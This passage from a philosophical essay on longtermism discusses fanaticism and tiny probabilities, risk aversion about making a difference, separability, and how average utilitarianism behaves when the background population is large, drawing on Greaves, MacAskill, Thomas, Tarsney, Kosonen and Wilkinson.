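Greaves and MacAskill tentatively dismiss the worry about tiny probabilities, citing the problems with timidity. They do not weigh these against the problems with recklessness, which Beckstead and Thomas also consider serious. The trilemma therefore supports Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion less than their discussion suggests.

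Recklessness also isn't quite what longtermists need. It implies that, for any long shot, some prize is large enough to justify taking it, but not that 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ lives are enough. Someone could also reject recklessness and still think it worth paying for a one-in-100,000 chance of saving that many lives. In his talk, Thomas said that recklessness is especially favourable to longtermism, but that longtermism might well be true without it.

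Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the relevant chances may not be that small. They estimate that $1 billion of AI safety spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. People already take precautions against smaller risks, such as the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride or a 500-mile drive.

The chances are much smaller for an individual. In a separate illustration, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $10 billion lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, and they put the effect of a $10,000 gift at one in ten billion. The correct figure is one in 100 billion. Their figure would be right if $1 billion were enough, as in their AI example. Both figures are smaller than the one in a billion by which they think a seat belt reduces the risk of death on a one-mile drive. They accept that such chances may be problematically small for individuals,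 though not for society.

These two verdicts are hard to reconcile. If 100,000 people each give $10,000, they give $1 billion in total. If they all ignore a chance of one in ten billion, nobody gives, and together they lose the one-in-100,000 chance that seemed worth paying for. Kosonen's thesis discusses such "each-we dilemmas" and whether donors should consider the difference they make together.

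The estimates of future population may have another tiny probability built into them. The low estimate of 10¹⁸ future lives could come, for instance, from a one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans settle the solar system. The chance that $1 billion of AI safety spending brings about that future is then about one in 100 trillion. The restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives avoids this problem because it covers only a future on Earth. But longtermists who use it can rely only on the AI example, for which the evidence is weak, because the other two examples no longer beat bednets.

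### Ignoring tiny chances

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The simplest version of this idea fails because we can divide any result into many slightly different ones, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas therefore offer a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ignores the best and worst extremes of each option's possible results, except to break ties. They reject this version too, because it implies that a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives would be no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one.

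Kosonen builds on Beckstead and Thomas to develop this form of timidity in more detail. One difficulty is that people who ignore small probabilities may be open to a "money pump", a series of choices that leads to a sure loss. Kosonen concludes that the paradoxes will force us to give up some compelling principle of rationality.

If we ignore tiny probabilities, how much of longtermism survives depends on which ones we ignore. Kosonen considers the probability of a catastrophe separately from the probability of making a difference. If we ignore the small chance that our donation will prevent a catastrophe, we lose the reason to give. But the risk of extinction may be well above any sensible threshold for ignoring it. Under tail discounting, even a minute reduction in that risk can then count in full.

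Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that we should look at the risk itself. Humanity is neither certain to die out without our help nor certain to survive with it, so we are choosing whether to shift a substantial probability very slightly, as a voter does in an election. He points out that if the risk of extinction is 50%, someone who uses tail discounting will value a tiny reduction just as highly as someone who maximises expected value, and he credits Kosonen with similar observations. Setting an upper limit on value may not help either. If humanity will probably survive and have a very good future, a sure benefit today will probably be added to a world already near the limit, where it counts for little.

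To avoid fanaticism in practice, we would therefore have to prefer some sure improvement to any sufficiently small shift in probability, whatever the stakes. Tarsney shows that this leads to circular preferences. Suppose a shift of one in 1,000 is small enough, and there are 1,000 equally likely ways the world could turn out, each with a value of 1,001. We are offered a trade that adds 1 in every case but takes away 1,001 in one of them. We accept, because the gain is certain and the loss has a probability of only one in 1,000. We then accept the same trade for each of the other cases. After 1,000 trades, every case has gained 1,000 and lost 1,001, so we have moved from a certain 1,001 to a certain 1,000.

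Tarsney suggests that we may have incomplete preferences, ranking neither the sure improvement nor the long shot above the other, so he does not conclude that we must be fanatical. On his view, it could be permissible either to work on extinction risk or to choose a more certain good. Such preferences are still mildly timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition, since somewhere in the devil's chain a trade is no longer better. Tarsney builds on their work and uses some of their points against strict opponents of fanaticism.

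### Wanting to make a difference

Some altruists want to be confident that they personally have done some good, while others want to be confident that the world goes well, whoever is responsible. Thomas examined the first attitude with Greaves, MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022). The two attitudes can lead to opposite choices about existential risk. Someone averse to risk about their own impact has reason to buy bednets, because a donation to reduce extinction risk will probably achieve nothing. Someone averse to risk about how the world goes may prefer to reduce extinction risk, because that makes a terrible result less likely. Greaves and MacAskill think that this second kind of risk aversion strengthens the case for longtermism. But someone who is more worried about a future full of suffering than about extinction would have reason to work on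 preventing that future instead.

The same distinction applies when we do not know the odds. Greaves and MacAskill describe an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. We will receive $100 if the ball drawn from it is red. We may add a bet that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn, either from the same urn or from one that we know to be half black. Considered alone, the bet on the second urn is less uncertain. But the bet on the first urn guarantees us $100 in total, because the ball must be red or black. Greaves and MacAskill think that altruists who dislike unknown odds should likewise consider the whole result. It is already very unclear how much danger humanity is in, and they see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparedness makes this less clear.

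Timid people could also answer the distant-galaxy problem by counting only the difference they make, since they could then disregard everyone their choice does not affect. Beckstead and Thomas refer to the 2022 paper for objections to this approach. That paper develops the objections for the case of risk aversion, but Beckstead and Thomas think they apply to all timid views. If the objections succeed, a donor cannot refuse to fund work on existential risk merely because the gift will probably achieve nothing. The donor would need a reason that concerns how the world is likely to go, such as doubt that the work lowers the risk at all.

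## Separability and the size of the population

Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average welfare, so unlike totalism, it makes the value of a new life depend on who else exists. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. New people can bring the average close to 1.5 but never above it, so an average utilitarian would rather help the existing people, however many new ones we could create. It therefore seems that average utilitarians can agree that the future may be vast and still put the present generation first.

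### The Egyptology objection

The best-known objection to average utilitarianism is that it makes ancient history relevant to the decision to have a child. Suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare of 5. If everyone else who ever lives has an average welfare of 4, the child raises the average and, on this view, makes the world better. But if the ancient Egyptians lived so well that the average is 6, having the child makes the world worse. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace the objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and the Egyptian example to Derek Parfit in 1984. Timidity has a similar problem, because it makes a person's choices depend on people in a distant galaxy.

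Separability rules out this kind of dependence. If one group of people is better than another, it must still be better when we add the same third group to both. Thomas's chapter *Separability and Population Ethics*, in the *Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022), is one of the works that Tarsney and colleagues cite for a result about what this principle implies. They also cite earlier work by the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson. The result combines separability with four other conditions:

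- Anonymity: it makes no difference which people have which lives.
- Completeness: of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Pareto: if the same people exist in two outcomes, the one that is better for some of them and worse for none is better.
- Continuity: tiny changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in value.

Together, these imply an additive view, on which each person contributes an amount that depends only on their own welfare, and the value of a population is the sum of these contributions. For a totalist, each person's contribution is their welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare. If the critical level is 3, a life with welfare 5 adds 2 and a life with welfare 1 takes away 2. Prioritarianism is also additive, but it gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off.

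The proof treats populations like numbers. Anonymity lets us combine groups in any order, as in addition, and separability lets us cancel a group that appears on both sides of a comparison, as we can cancel a number on both sides of an inequality. The value of a population must then be the sum of the values its members would have if each were the only person in the world. Pareto ensures that this value rises with welfare, and completeness and continuity ensure that we can express it as an ordinary number.

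On an additive view, a million times as many equally good lives count for a million times as much, whoever else exists. But separability does not imply that more lives are better, since adding lives below the critical level makes a population worse.

We can accept the Egyptology objection without accepting separability in every case. Tarsney and colleagues mention an egalitarian who objects to inequality only between people who trade with each other or belong to the same political community. For this egalitarian, whether we should create a child can depend on how well the child's neighbours live, which is much less strange than if it depended on how well ancient Egyptians lived.

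To keep averages while escaping the objection, the philosopher Kalle Grill proposed averaging welfare among people born at about the same time and then adding up the averages. Tarsney and colleagues reply that an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still need to know about the Egyptians of her own day, whom she could never reach. They also show that Grill's view can favour a change that is worse for everyone. Suppose two people with welfare levels of 31 and 21 are born in one period, and a third person, at 11, is born in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the second person is instead born a period later and all three are worse off by 1, the averages are 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

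### Average utilitarianism in a large world

Tarsney and Thomas show that average utilitarians who expect to resist arguments from the size of the future may be unable to, precisely because average utilitarianism implies that unaffected people matter. Carl Shulman had sketched the idea in a 2014 blog post, but without their formal results.

Suppose a background population of N people has an average welfare of c, and we add a group of n people with an average of a. Total welfare rises from Nc to Nc + na, and the new average is this total divided by N + n. Subtracting the old average, c, gives

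change in the average = n(a − c) / (N + n)

The numerator is the value that critical-level utilitarianism gives the new group if the critical level is c. The denominator depends on the size of the group, but it is almost the same for every option if the background population is large enough. Average utilitarianism then ranks the options as critical-level utilitarianism does, with the background average as the critical level.

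For example, suppose 100 people have a welfare of 2. We can create a million people at 5, or raise the original 100 to 6. The effect on the average depends on how many other people exist at a welfare of 2:

| Other people at welfare 2 | Create a million people at 5 | Raise the 100 people to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.9997 | +4 |
| 34 | +2.9996 | +2.985 |
| A trillion | +0.000003 | +0.0000000004 |

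With nobody else in the world, helping the 100 is better than creating the million people. It takes only 34 others to reverse the ranking. With a trillion others, both options barely change the average, but creating the million people does about 7,500 times as much good, because we are in effect comparing 3,000,000 with 400.

Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for other views. "Variable value" views, on which extra lives matter less as the population grows, also come to agree with critical-level utilitarianism. Several egalitarian views come to agree with prioritarianism. One exception ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight given to the person just below. If enough people already have a welfare of 100, then on this view adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. Tarsney and Thomas regard some of the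 view's implications as crazy.

### The value of survival to an average utilitarian

To see what this means for existential risk, Tarsney and Thomas ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to make a catastrophe less likely. They suppose that ten billion people are alive with an average welfare of 1, and that the risk of catastrophe is 50%. If humanity survives, there will be 10¹⁷ future people with an average of 2, which is roughly what Earth could support over a billion years. The background population has an average of 0. From their results, we can calculate the largest sacrifice worth making to lower the risk by one in 100 million:

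| View | Background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | None | 0.000002% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 0.004% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 20% |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Any size | 20% |

Since the critical level here is 0, the last row also applies to totalism. With a background population of 10²⁰, average utilitarians and totalists agree almost exactly.

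Average utilitarians and totalists agree this closely only if the background is much larger than the future. If the background is much larger than the present generation but much smaller than the future, the value average utilitarians place on survival depends on the size of the background, and adding more future people makes almost no difference. If we keep the background at 10²⁰ but replace 10¹⁷ future people with 10²⁴, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, an average utilitarian values survival about 1/5,000 as much as a totalist does, which is still enough to justify very large sacrifices.

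Only about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, so the argument relies mainly on animals. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that at least a tenth of them died each year. This gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Alien civilisations could make the background population far larger, since the universe is at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach, but their existence is speculative.

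Some readers of the paper suggested that a mouse should count for less than a human. Tarsney and Thomas reply that even if we weight mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, their population is still about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population. This reply is only partly successful. As the table shows, survival is 2,000 times more important with a background population of 10¹³ than with none, but still 5,000 times less important than it is for a totalist.

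Another way out is to count only those whom our actions could still affect, which excludes the past and distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas object that we should want to make the world better, not just our part of it. They also show that two average utilitarians who follow this rule can work against each other. Suppose Alice must create either one person at 0, who will die before Bob makes his choice, or one person at −1, who will live after it. Bob will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Alice creates the person at 0, Bob will ignore that person and create the one at 6, and the average will be 3 by Alice's count. If she creates the person at −1, Bob will create the three at 5 because they offset the bad life more, and the average will be 3.5. So Alice creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three at 5.

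Even if we ignore the past, much of the future may count as background. For example, our choices may change which wild animals are born over the next century but barely change how many live at each level of welfare.

### When survival counts against us

A large background population makes humanity's survival matter more to an average utilitarian, but survival could be either good or bad. If the trillion people in the earlier example had an average welfare of 6, each new person at 5 would lower the average, and creating a million of them would count as −1,000,000. Tarsney and Thomas think the average for wild animals is probably close to zero and may be negative, since most die young. In that case, any future lives worth living would count in favour of survival. If most of the background consists of advanced aliens, the average could be very high, and a good human future could then be worse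 than no human future.

An average utilitarian therefore needs to know how well prehistoric fish lived, and perhaps how well aliens live, to decide whether humanity should survive. This makes the Egyptology objection more serious, because facts about these lives could reverse the view's most important practical implication. Critical-level utilitarians must choose a critical level, but no discovery about the past can change it.

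Large backgrounds also bring back problems that average utilitarianism was supposed to avoid. If the background average is zero, adding enough people with barely good lives is better than adding a smaller number with wonderful lives. If the average is high, it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones. Tarsney and colleagues give the example of ten people, each with a welfare of 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, but adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5.

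Tarsney and Thomas add that totalists could exploit average utilitarians. If totalists in the Andromeda galaxy created a vast number of animals with welfare close to zero and sent us proof, average utilitarians in our galaxy would have to start acting like totalists. They do not think this is a strong reason to reject average utilitarianism, since nearly everyone can be exploited in some way.

### The price of rejecting longtermism outright

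Many critics think longtermism would be false even if the future were enormous and we had promising ways to improve it. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) works out which principles these critics have to give up. They must deny the fairly weak claim that, for some possible future, a chance of one in 1,000 or less of improving it is better than a guaranteed benefit to everyone alive now, even though the improved future would contain different people.

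Wilkinson begins with a case that involves no risk. Suppose there is one present person and there will be two future people. Under the first option, the present person has a great life, with a welfare of 1, and the future people have okay lives, at 0. Under the second, the present person has 0 and two different future people have 1 each. By anonymity, the second option is exactly as good as giving 1 to the present person, 1 to one of the original future people and 0 to the other. That outcome is better than the first option for one person and worse for nobody. So anyone who denies that the second option is better than the first must give up anonymity, Pareto or transitivity.

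Critics who hold person-affecting views may be willing to reject anonymity, so Wilkinson offers another proof, which replaces it with the principle that we can always compare outcomes containing the same number of people. He adds a third outcome, so that the three form a circle in which each relates to the next as the great present relates to the great future. If a great future is never better, each outcome is at least as good as the next, and by transitivity all three are equally good. But then improving one person's life in one outcome would make that outcome better than another, which the critic says is impossible. Someone with a narrow person-affecting view must therefore give up comparability, transitivity or Pareto.

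To bring in risk, Wilkinson adapts the chain of trades from Beckstead and Thomas, starting with a guaranteed great future. Unless we are timid or reject transitivity, we end up preferring a one-in-1,000 chance of a fantastic future to the guaranteed one. He also argues that if the same people will exist either way, each future person could be better off in expectation with that chance than with a guaranteed great life, while present people would be unaffected. Refusing the gamble would then worsen some people's prospects and improve nobody's.

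Another argument relies on separability and draws directly on Thomas's 2022 chapter. Wilkinson follows the chapter's proof to show that separability, anonymity and a very weak form of Pareto, which covers only worlds with one person, imply an additive view. He then adds stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. A one-in-1,000 chance of a great future does not stochastically dominate a certain benefit now. But it does if we add the same extremely uncertain background value to both options, provided the uncertainty is wide enough and there are at least 1,001 future people for each present person. Separability then lets us remove the background without changing which option is better, so the chance of a great future is better without it too. Wilkinson applies separability only to backgrounds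 that are statistically independent of the options, which avoids the contradiction that Russell found using linked coin tosses.

Rejecting separability is therefore not enough to avoid longtermism. Average utilitarians reject it, but they accept anonymity, Pareto and transitivity, so they must agree that a great future can be better than a great present. Wilkinson also cites an earlier version of the paper by Tarsney and Thomas as evidence that longtermism does not require totalism. He thinks that denying longtermism on purely ethical grounds has implications that are too hard to accept, and that critics would do better to dispute its factual claims, as Thorstad does.

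His results have less bearing on extinction. Most of them compare futures of the same size, and he extends them to larger populations by adding the principle that an extra person with an excellent life does not make an otherwise better outcome worse. But in all these cases, there are people in the far future whichever option we choose. The results show that making the future both better and larger can justify a loss to people now, but not that having a future at all justifies that loss. An additive view can support this further claim if future lives are good enough to exceed its critical level, since enough of them will then outweigh any loss to the present generation. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry can accept Thomas's results without accepting the further claim.
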